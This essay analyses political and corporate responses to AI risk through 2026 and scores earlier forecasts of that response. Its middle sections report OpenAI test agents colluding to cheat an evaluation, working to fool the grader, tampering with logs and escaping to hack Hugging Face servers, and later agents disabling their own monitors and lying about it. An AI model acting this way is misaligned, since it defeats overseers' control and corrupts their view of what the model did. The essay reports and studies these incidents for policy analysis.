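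President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to tell the government when they were training a very large model (one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations) and to share the results of safety tests. Two days later, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test new models. Anthropic had promised in September to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards.

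The US Congress passed no comparable law. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, but bills on deceptive election advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite bipartisan support. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argue in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the secrecy also hurt the bills' chances, because the press and the public never heard why anyone needed to act. They had asked Schumer at the time to open the meetings, so they were involved in the dispute they are judging.

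President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A year later, his administration was also opposing state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. The letter does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with voters, since he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote.

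In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pause pledge. Under its new policy, it no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In Tan's race model, a player that expects its rivals to continue would make the same choice.

Some of the early government efforts survived. The British and American institutes still test models, though both governments removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. The European Union added rules for general-purpose AI models to its AI Act after ChatGPT appeared, and the act became law in 2024. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere. Fiefia's bill and one of the main bills now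 before Congress also use the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations from Biden's order.

This is roughly what Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts. Agencies and laws outlasted the alarm that produced them, while Biden's order and Anthropic's pledge ended because a single president or company could cancel them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents in supposedly isolated environments, and some of the tasks could not be solved honestly. Since May, agents had been leaving one another messages in a store for software packages. Leech and Fraser (2026) write in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* that 1,196 agents found this message board in July and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating. Within four hours, the agents had devised a cheat that worked for the whole test.

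Some agents also escaped onto the internet. They used exposed Hugging Face passwords and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of the company's servers and gained full control of one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the attack did not affect customers' data or interrupt any service.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming the culprit. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. Leech and Fraser consider this the most severe case yet of AI acting against its developer's intentions. They also fault OpenAI for missing two months of signs even though the agents were writing in something close to English on OpenAI's computers.

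The attack was a warning shot, but it is less clear whether it was a focusing event. Two members of Congress introduced a bill within two days of OpenAI's announcement, and Hugging Face's chief executive discussed the attack on national television on 2 August. The newsletter writer Karl Herbst was therefore exaggerating when he complained on 3 September that "almost nobody noticed" (Herbst, 2026, in *The Movie We Can't Make*). But most politicians paid much more attention in September, after Jacob Coxon and other current and former AI company employees gave their warnings.

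### What developers did

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, another agent got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

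OpenAI had to give something up to make these pauses, so they are better evidence of concern than signing a statement. But the first pause was short. If a capability doubles every four months, a two-week delay leaves it about 8 percent lower than it would have been. The main benefit of such a pause is the chance to repair safeguards, so its value depends on whether the repairs work.

Other developers also called for slower progress. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers endorsed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic had dropped its own pause pledge seven months earlier, but refusing to stop alone is consistent with wanting everyone to slow down together. A joint slowdown would also hurt a company much less, because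 its competitors would slow down too.

In November, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organizations examine its systems from within, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Goodfire will analyze models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests.

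The evaluators will be able to see source code, training data and unreleased models. This access matters because the danger in July arose inside the company, before any release. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and no federal law requires it to renew the agreements. The evaluators may also struggle to keep up, since AI systems are changing faster than the methods for testing them (Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

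### Congress before the elections

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a company to slow or stop a system, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If a company offers such a system to others, the bill applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

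The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports. The secretary of commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill grew out of a draft from June, so it was not simply a reaction to the attack. Its first version would have overridden many state laws, which made it unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates.

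Interest in these bills surged in September. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported several new efforts in the week after the AI employees spoke out. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, cited the agent swarms when they asked for a vote on their existing bill for federal testing of AI. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

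None of this became law before the elections on 3 November. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a halt would let China overtake the United States. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, at the height of the public argument. John Kennedy, a Republican senator whose own kill-switch bill would have left companies in control of the switch, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill before the elections would be impossible (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

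### The president's accord

Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed an accord on AI safety with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company.

The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor their models, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou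 inteligenci?* (2026), the force was meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead.

The accord gained its first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The controls are meant to keep models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", which happened at Hugging Face. The accord has already had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators.

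Barnett expected governments to regulate AI because people would recognize the danger. Trump publicly denied the danger but still obtained safety commitments. A president who is not alarmed may respond to voters and business leaders who are, but he is likely to choose a measure that requires little sacrifice from him or the companies.

### States, voters and the European Union

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accused the company of failing to secure and monitor its tests and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI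 replied that every major developer faces the same problem and that the suit singles it out. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

Bonta relied on public nuisance law and an unfair competition statute. Neither is specific to AI, so he did not have to wait for new legislation. At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over harm to ChatGPT users, including children. California and Illinois passed further AI laws in 2026.

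In August 2026, the European Union gained its main new power over AI, on schedule rather than in reaction to the attack. The European Commission could now enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. In July, the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules deal mainly with unfair or unsafe decisions about individuals, so the delay matters less for preventing loss of control than it might seem.

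American voters acted most directly against data centers. On 3 November, they decided 41 local measures in ten states and favored limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them. Of the 27, five were full bans, 12 were partial bans and two had no legal force. Crowell & Moring's statement that voters had passed more than 40 restrictions is therefore not quite right.

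### The new Congress and the veto

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most AI bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even a united party would need 11 Republican senators and, with 259 House seats, 31 House Republicans.

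Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thinks the Senate could probably reach 60 votes, but that overriding a veto would be hard at the current level of concern. He points out that Congress could attach AI measures to bills a president can hardly refuse, such as the annual defense bill, and could question company staff under oath. These methods are better suited to modest measures, such as funding the government's testing institute, than to the slowdown he wants.

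The bills became stronger after the elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals under consideration by 4 December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government limit how fast a developer's AI improves, and require people to oversee AI systems that do AI research.

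Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Obernolte has not joined the new version of his own FRONTIER bill. Democrats are also divided, with some future committee leaders lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work. However, more than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to advise Congress quickly after an AI incident.

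### How quickly the measures came

The table below measures the first wave's delay from ChatGPT's release and the second wave's from 21 July 2026, when OpenAI said its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

| Date | Measure | Response lag | Binding or voluntary | Main danger addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | 11 months | Binding, revoked in January 2025 | Misuse and unsafe models, among others |
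| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | 11 months | Voluntary | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | 34 months | Binding | Catastrophe from advanced AI |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement of rules for general-purpose models | 44 months | Binding | Large-scale risks, copyright, secrecy |
| 23 July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act introduced | 2 days | Not law | Dangerous systems already on the market |
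| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces first training pause | 4 weeks | Voluntary | Agents acting against instructions |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | 10 weeks | Voluntary | Unsafe models |
| 3 November 2026 | 27 local data center measures | 15 weeks | 25 binding | Electricity costs, land and water use |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | 17 weeks | Binding only if a court orders changes | Unsafe testing |
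| Early December 2026 | SAFE AI Act drafted | 19 weeks | Not law | Loss of control and very fast progress |

A bill or a lawsuit does not by itself end the response lag. By December, only the developers' own measures might have ended the lag for loss of control. The lag is longer if it is counted from May, when OpenAI could have found the agents' message board.

Congress was not yet late by the standards of past disasters. The *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a federal law after 17 months, and fewer than five months had passed since the attack. But most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would begin only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in February 2027 and Trump signed it, those duties would start in August 2028, 25 months after the attack. In those 25 months, a capability that doubles every four months would grow about 76-fold. The government could issue emergency orders almost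 immediately after the act became law, but this would help only if officials recognized the emergency.

### How well the measures fit the danger

The Kill Switch Act was the fastest response in Congress, but it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach that prompted it. The bill covers incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and the breach began in such a test. The bill also covers systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

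Exempting tests makes sense because developers need to provoke dangerous behavior to find it, and they might test less if they had to report every bad result to Homeland Security. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers has left the test environment. The bill could instead exempt only incidents that stay within that environment and require a report as soon as one extends beyond it. As the bill stands, OpenAI could argue that the whole attack was part of a structured test.

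Other measures deal more directly with the risks of testing AI models. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is about testing, and Bonk (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* that it accuses the company of lacking the monitoring needed to protect people. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply to a model still in development. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others, which would give them a reason to secure their tests as well as their products.

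In November, weeks after voters had rejected so many data centers, the Senate passed a bill that would make them easier to build by speeding up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The House passed it by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December (MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026)). That night, the White House announced that the bill was on its way to Trump, who was expected to sign it (*Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026)). Senator Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centers (Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026)).

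Supporters had other reasons for backing the bill. Clean energy companies wanted to connect their projects to the grid, unions wanted construction jobs, and some legislators expected cheaper electricity and lower emissions. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill as introduced also required a federal regulator to protect other customers from data centers' energy costs. The legislation may therefore address the complaint about electricity prices while making it easier to expand AI.

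The local votes are not much better suited to preventing loss of control. Many of the limits apply only to large projects, often those above 25 megawatts, and a developer can build in another town. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* also notes that existing data centers may become more valuable because they will face less competition. If enough places adopted limits, a shortage of computing power would slow AI development, but models trained on the remaining computers would be just as hard to control.

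### Other causes of the response

The data center votes probably had little to do with Hugging Face. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, and campaigns for a November ballot usually have to begin well before summer ends. Six local votes before November had also gone against data centers. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), a Florida organizer said that people he visited almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) also mentions electricity costs, as well as local control.

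Job fears and distrust of large companies shaped some proposals in Congress. In July, Senator Mark Warner proposed a fund for retraining workers. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring AI companies worth at least $1 billion to get permission from Congress to operate. Her plan would put a union representative on each company's board and stop companies from owning both AI models and the computing infrastructure they run on, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan also includes government safety tests, but much of it would be just as relevant if AI could never escape human control. Leicht had warned that unions and other groups would bring their own aims.

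A scandal about Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, gave Congress another reason to act. In the autumn, officials and journalists raised questions about its chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset and about a customer accused of helping send restricted chips to China. Both parties then pushed for stricter limits on chip exports. These limits could slow Chinese AI development and, as Wiblin hopes, might help with a future treaty, but legislators mainly wanted to stop China from catching up.

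The effect of Coxon's resignation is harder to separate from that of the attack. The first Kill Switch bill and OpenAI's August pause came before he spoke, so he cannot have caused them. The surge in Congress came within a week of the employees' warnings and almost two months after the attack, which suggests the warnings mattered more to its timing. But the attack made those warnings easier to believe, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited both rogue agents and the need for independent tests. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation together did more than anything else to build support in Congress.

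Advocates and legislators had also prepared proposals before the public became alarmed. Birkland's theory predicts that such preparation helps, and it did speed up the introduction of bills. Political spending worked against them. Capital B reports that Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the elections. A group opposed to data centers estimated that companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, but the companies lost nearly every vote. They may find it easier to influence the wording of a federal safety bill, which fewer voters will follow closely.

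### Signs of habituation and of mounting alarm

OpenAI's treatment of dangerous capabilities shows some signs of habituation. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, and began releasing it two days later. The company limited access to the model's strongest hacking abilities and made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the release only of models rated medium or lower after safeguards. Astra's rating describes what it can do without safeguards, so the comparison does not prove that OpenAI accepted more risk. It does show that the company had come to think it could manage a capability that once sounded like a reason to stop.

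Incidents also continued after the attack. On 3 October an OpenAI agent switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system, and three days later another removed its own monitor and denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) called the incidents the latest in a string of safety scares. OpenAI investigated and published the cases, much as NASA's engineers documented damage to the shuttle's seals, while agents kept doing its internal programming. But OpenAI had not simply come to accept such behavior as normal, since it also shelved a model for not staying within its limits.

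Proposals in Congress became stronger as AI incidents continued. In July, Lieu and Moran wanted a switch for systems on the market, and by December other members wanted evaluators inside the companies and limits on how fast AI could improve. These bills have not passed, and their sponsors may have proposed more because the elections changed who would control Congress. But if politicians had grown used to AI incidents, we would expect their proposals to weaken or disappear, as many did after 2023.

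Some officials had begun to suspect AI without evidence. In November, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration. The secretary of homeland security said on television that a contact thought superintelligence might be responsible, though he added that he was 98 percent sure the failures were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports more ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug. Leicht worried that people would fail to notice AI's part in a disaster. After enough frightening news, they may also blame AI for accidents it did not cause, which could waste investigators' time and make real incidents easier to dismiss.

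Repeated incidents can also have more effect in court than in the news. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told it of more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Few people would have followed 80 separate news stories about failed tests, but Bonta can present the incidents together as a pattern. Each additional incident makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the Hugging Face attack was a freak accident.

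## How forecasts of society's reaction to AI have fared

By December 2026, governments, companies and voters had reacted to AI enough to check some forecasts of their reactions. Checking these forecasts is the most direct test of sleepwalk bias in AI forecasting, because it doesn't require knowing how dangerous AI really is. Forecasters made the error Schubert described if they underestimated the alarm or action, and the opposite error if they overestimated it.

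### Hobbhahn's forgotten incident and the summer of 2026

In Hobbhahn's 2022 story, a medical AI hacks a large computing cluster, its operators have to destroy the facility to stop it, and the news is forgotten within days. Schubert disagreed with him on three points, which correspond to alarm, action and fit. He expected the public to worry more about harm from AI, governments to be stronger relative to companies and their profits, and the official response to be less misdirected. Schubert found it notable that Hobbhahn was gloomy about both the public and governments, since the two questions are fairly independent. One possible explanation is a general bias toward expecting inaction.

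The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the nearest real counterpart to the medical AI. People did not forget it within days, so Schubert was right on this point and Hobbhahn was wrong. Members of Congress introduced a bill the same month, California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, and legislators were still strengthening their proposals in December.

Schubert was less clearly right about the general public. Quinnipiac's polls found no increase between March and September in the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI, and most of the visible reaction came from politicians and people in the industry. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in late July and August that tested messages about AI risk. The consultancy recommends starting with jobs, data centers and harm to children before bringing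 up the attack. It says this order worked with men and women of both ideologies. But the researchers told participants about the attack, so the reactions don't show that participants would have remembered it unprompted.

The real incident was milder than the imagined one. OpenAI's agents threatened nobody, and nobody had to demolish a building. This makes Hobbhahn's error look larger, because he wrote that even billions of dollars of damage would stay in the news for only a few days, while the real attack did much less damage and was still causing political trouble four months later.

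The agents' behavior was also unusually easy to see as sinister. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they concluded that the program scoring their test would check their transcripts and catch them cheating, and they spent five days in organized research teams working out how to fool it. They looked for ways to swap hard problems for easy ones and partly succeeded in tampering with the logs of their activity. Their aim was harder to sympathize with than the medical AI's, which was to lengthen human life. Investigators could also read the agents' messages and publish what they found, whereas in Hobbhahn's story nobody really understands most of the strange incidents.

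The most important difference is that Hobbhahn's public has lived through years of odd AI behavior by the time the medical AI goes wrong, while in July 2026 an attack by a swarm of agents was still new. His story could therefore still turn out to be right about, say, the tenth such attack. He set the medical AI in the 2030s, but in April 2023 he added that he expected many of the events he had placed in that decade to happen before 2030. In a later comment, he still thought the story's main error was its dates.

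Hobbhahn overestimated the reaction to one of the incidents he imagined for the 2020s. In his story, a YouTuber trains a chatbot on Nazi texts and gives it a Twitter account. While he sleeps, it incites violence and insults more than 1,000 people, and he goes to prison for a couple of years. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, formerly Twitter, and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologized and nobody went to prison. Within a week, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The real reaction may have been milder because a company with powerful customers is harder to punish than a lone YouTuber.

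In another incident Hobbhahn describes, a hedge fund's AI spreads false stories online to make money on the stock market and ruins a large pension fund. The government wants to punish the hedge fund but can't find a law it has broken. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on laws not written for AI. If the courts reject the state's claims, Hobbhahn will have been right about the gap in the law.

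He also expected officials in the 2020s to be too busy with scams, discrimination and other immediate problems to pass any fundamental AI law. He thought long-term dangers would rarely reach the legislative agenda because voters would not care about them. Those dangers did reach the agenda in Congress, which was considering limits on how fast AI may improve but had passed no such law by early December 2026. His forecast that no fundamental law would pass was therefore right for Congress, but less accurate for California and the European Union.

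A commenter on Hobbhahn's story better described how the politics might change. The commenter thought economic incentives to develop AI were strong, but that social pressure could overcome them "if the right people start to object". In September 2026, current and former employees of the leading AI companies objected, and interest in Congress surged within a week.

### Yudkowsky's alarm that would never ring

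Yudkowsky's 2017 claim that there would be no fire alarm for AGI covered both talking about the danger and acting on it. He underestimated how much people would talk about it, since people in the industry now discuss extinction openly. His claim has held up better on action, because people who agree that the danger is real still disagree about what to do.

Yudkowsky made a related forecast in *After critical event W happens, they still won't believe you* (2013). He distrusted predictions that some future event would make everyone see the truth and support the forecaster's preferred policy. The Hugging Face attack mostly supported his view, since it persuaded some politicians but not Trump or the speaker of the House.

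*The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows more room for a reaction. It lists earlier warning signs that it says the world ignored. Microsoft's Bing chatbot had written about engineering deadly viruses, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had deceived their testers, and a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI had tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. The supplement concludes that a sign would have to be much more blatant to have a major effect. The attack was more blatant and did have an effect, which fits the forecast, but the forecast was almost impossible to get wrong because people can call any incident that provokes a response "more blatant" afterward.

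### Barnett's probabilities and his critics

In his main forecast, made in November 2023, Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He raised the range to 75 to 94 percent if transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives by then.

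Barnett gave examples of requirements that would count. Developers might have to test a model in a simulation, search its internal workings for hidden motives, or use another model as a lie detector. They might have to question the model after altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, which he compared to getting it drunk. They might also have to make many slightly different copies, in the hope that an honest one would expose the others.

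Barnett wrote the conditions into a question on Manifold, a prediction market where people mostly bet play money. No federal law required such tests by early December 2026, so he had not yet won, but he cannot lose before 2035.

Three years without such a rule count only slightly against Barnett. If the rule's overall chance was 75 percent, the middle of his range, and it had the same chance of arriving each year, there was a 68 percent chance that it would not have arrived by now. For a skeptic who gave the rule only a 25 percent chance by 2035, that figure would have been 92 percent. Someone who began evenly divided between Barnett and the skeptic should now give the skeptic about a 58 percent chance of being right. Even that shift is too large, because Barnett expected rules to follow the spread of powerful AI, which makes them more likely in later years.

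Barnett also expected regulation to become stricter and wider as AI improved, alongside growing public fear of losing control. A commenter replied that the trend might stall or reverse. It did reverse at the federal level under Trump, so Barnett had expected too much federal action in 2025 and early 2026, though California and the European Union moved in the direction he predicted. The commenter had also doubted that the trend would continue without campaigners. The reversal did not test this, because campaigners were still at work when it happened.

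Another commenter put the chance at about 40 percent that, by late 2025, respected AI safety experts from different camps would clearly call Biden's order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Trump cancelled the order before anyone could see its full effect. Even a clear result would have been weak evidence about the commenter's judgment, because a 40 percent forecast fits either result almost equally well.

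The pessimists have been right so far about whether society's response would fit the problem. As Oliver Habryka expected, no government has required tests that still work when an AI is deceiving the testers. Apollo Research's planned study of OpenAI's models comes close, but OpenAI agreed to it voluntarily. One of Barnett's critics bet on Barnett's side of the Manifold question, but also thought deceptive AI would probably remain a mostly unsolved problem in 2035. Those two views are consistent, because a government can require sensible tests that don't work well enough.

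Some of Barnett's readers acknowledged sleepwalk bias in themselves, without using the term. One wrote that much of the AI safety community, including the commenter, had been wrong about how much regulation there would be and how soon. Schubert had wondered whether specialists shared the bias, and this is some evidence that they did. But the comment dates from the week of Biden's order, when regulation seemed to be advancing everywhere, and the commenter might have been less impressed by its progress two years later.

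### The backlash in AI 2027

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland said they were highly uncertain but hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

In the scenario, the public reaction peaks in October 2027, when a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* that a secret AI is out of control. A huge backlash follows, and 20 percent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House then puts government officials on a joint committee that oversees the leading AI company. In one ending the committee slows development, and in the other it continues and AI kills everyone.

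Parts of the reaction predicted in *AI 2027* came about a year early. Insiders' warnings dominated the news in September 2026, and the president signed a safety accord with the leading companies that month. But the accord relies on company boards and outside auditors, while in the scenario officials help run the company. *AI 2027* may therefore have predicted too strong a final measure.

The scenario's creators have begun to grade it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress, in areas such as coding ability, revenue and computing power, was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. But the grades cover only 2025, and most of the public and government reaction in the scenario comes later, so they provide almost no evidence of how well its creators predicted that reaction.

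If events unfolded at 65 percent of the scenario's pace from April 2025, its October 2027 backlash would come in about February 2029. A smaller backlash came in 2026, even though AI had been developing more slowly than in the scenario. Progress may have sped up since the grading, but this suggests that people reacted to less powerful AI than *AI 2027* predicted.

The scenario also predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents in ordinary use as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. AI Futures Project lists Grok's MechaHitler episode as a possible counterexample, because the behavior was partly prompted by users and partly Grok's own. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to the scenario, forecast that nothing particularly scary would happen by the end of 2027, apart from the kind of hype that already existed in 2025. Many people would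 say the Hugging Face attack has already refuted this forecast.

These are errors about AI rather than about people. A forecaster who expects no frightening incidents will expect little alarm, even if they understand perfectly how people react to such incidents. To test for sleepwalk bias, we would need to know how the forecaster thought people would respond if such an incident happened.

### How many voters will put AI first

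Several forecasts concern the share of Americans who will name AI as the country's most important problem. *AI 2027* put it at 20 percent in October 2027. One of Barnett's critics forecast that it would be below 10 percent in 2028. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's forecasts, the question *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* stood at 11.7 percent for January 2028. Ninety-six people had taken part by early July 2026, before the attack.

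The Metaculus forecasters expected public concern about AI to rise sharply by 2028. One reason listed on the page for choosing a lower figure was that all technology issues together were below 0.5 percent, so reaching 11.7 percent would take at least a 23-fold rise. AI would have to overtake inflation, at 9 percent, and come close to immigration, at 14 percent.

Others thought political action was still far off. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a Marginal Revolution blog post from May, argued that a populist backlash might be coming but had not arrived. AI ranked 29th among Americans' concerns in a survey by the pollster David Shor. Americans had also disliked social media for ten years without any meaningful political action, so disliking AI need not lead to any either.

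The comparison with social media soon looked too pessimistic. In November, voters favored limits in almost all local measures on data centers, and a majority in one exit poll called AI and data centers an important factor in their vote. But an exit poll question about one issue is hard to compare with a survey that ranks many, and electricity bills probably explain much of the anger. The post may have been right that few Americans cared much about AI itself in May.

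### The scores so far

The table below scores each forecast against what had happened by early December 2026. "Too little" means the forecaster expected less reaction than occurred, which is the kind of error sleepwalk bias would produce.

| Forecast | Alarm | Action | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2017 | Too little | About right so far | No forecast |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | Too little | Too little on bills, about right on federal laws | Partly right |
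| Schubert's reply to Hobbhahn | Right about politicians, unproven for the public | Undecided | Undecided |
| Barnett, 2023 | About right | Too much at first, undecided for 2035 | Too much so far |
| Barnett's critics, 2023 | Undecided until 2028 | Right about a reversal | About right so far |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Too late | Too late, perhaps too strong | Undecided |
| Marginal Revolution, 2026 | Too little | Too little on data centers | No forecast |
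| Metaculus, 2026 | Undecided until 2028 | No forecast | No forecast |

When forecasts were wrong about alarm, they mostly underestimated it, as Schubert predicted. Their errors about action went in both directions, and pessimists who doubted that the action would match the danger have had little to retract so far. If this pattern holds, a forecaster should expect more alarm than the gloomiest stories describe, but shouldn't assume that it will produce laws that reduce the danger.

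### Why these scores are weak evidence

These forecasts are not a random sample. Barnett quoted Hobbhahn's story because it was a clear example of an inattentive public, so it is unsurprising that the story underestimated the public's attention. Correct forecasts of a moderate reaction attract less comment.

Nearly every score for alarm also depends on the attack of July 2026 and the warnings that followed, much as the Ebola models all depended on one epidemic. Scoring the forecasts earlier would have given different results. In November 2023, Barnett's forecast looked right and Hobbhahn's looked far too gloomy. By February 2026, after Trump had revoked Biden's order and Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge, Hobbhahn's looked much better.

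Vague wording makes some forecasts impossible to score. One of Barnett's commenters found it "totally plausible" that a government would pass mostly sensible rules but leave a huge gap for open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. Another thought it plausible that the United States would ban or seriously restrict the most powerful open-source models. Because both commenters only called these outcomes plausible, nothing that happens could prove either of them wrong. Scoring even Barnett's careful question depends on what counts as a "sensible" requirement.

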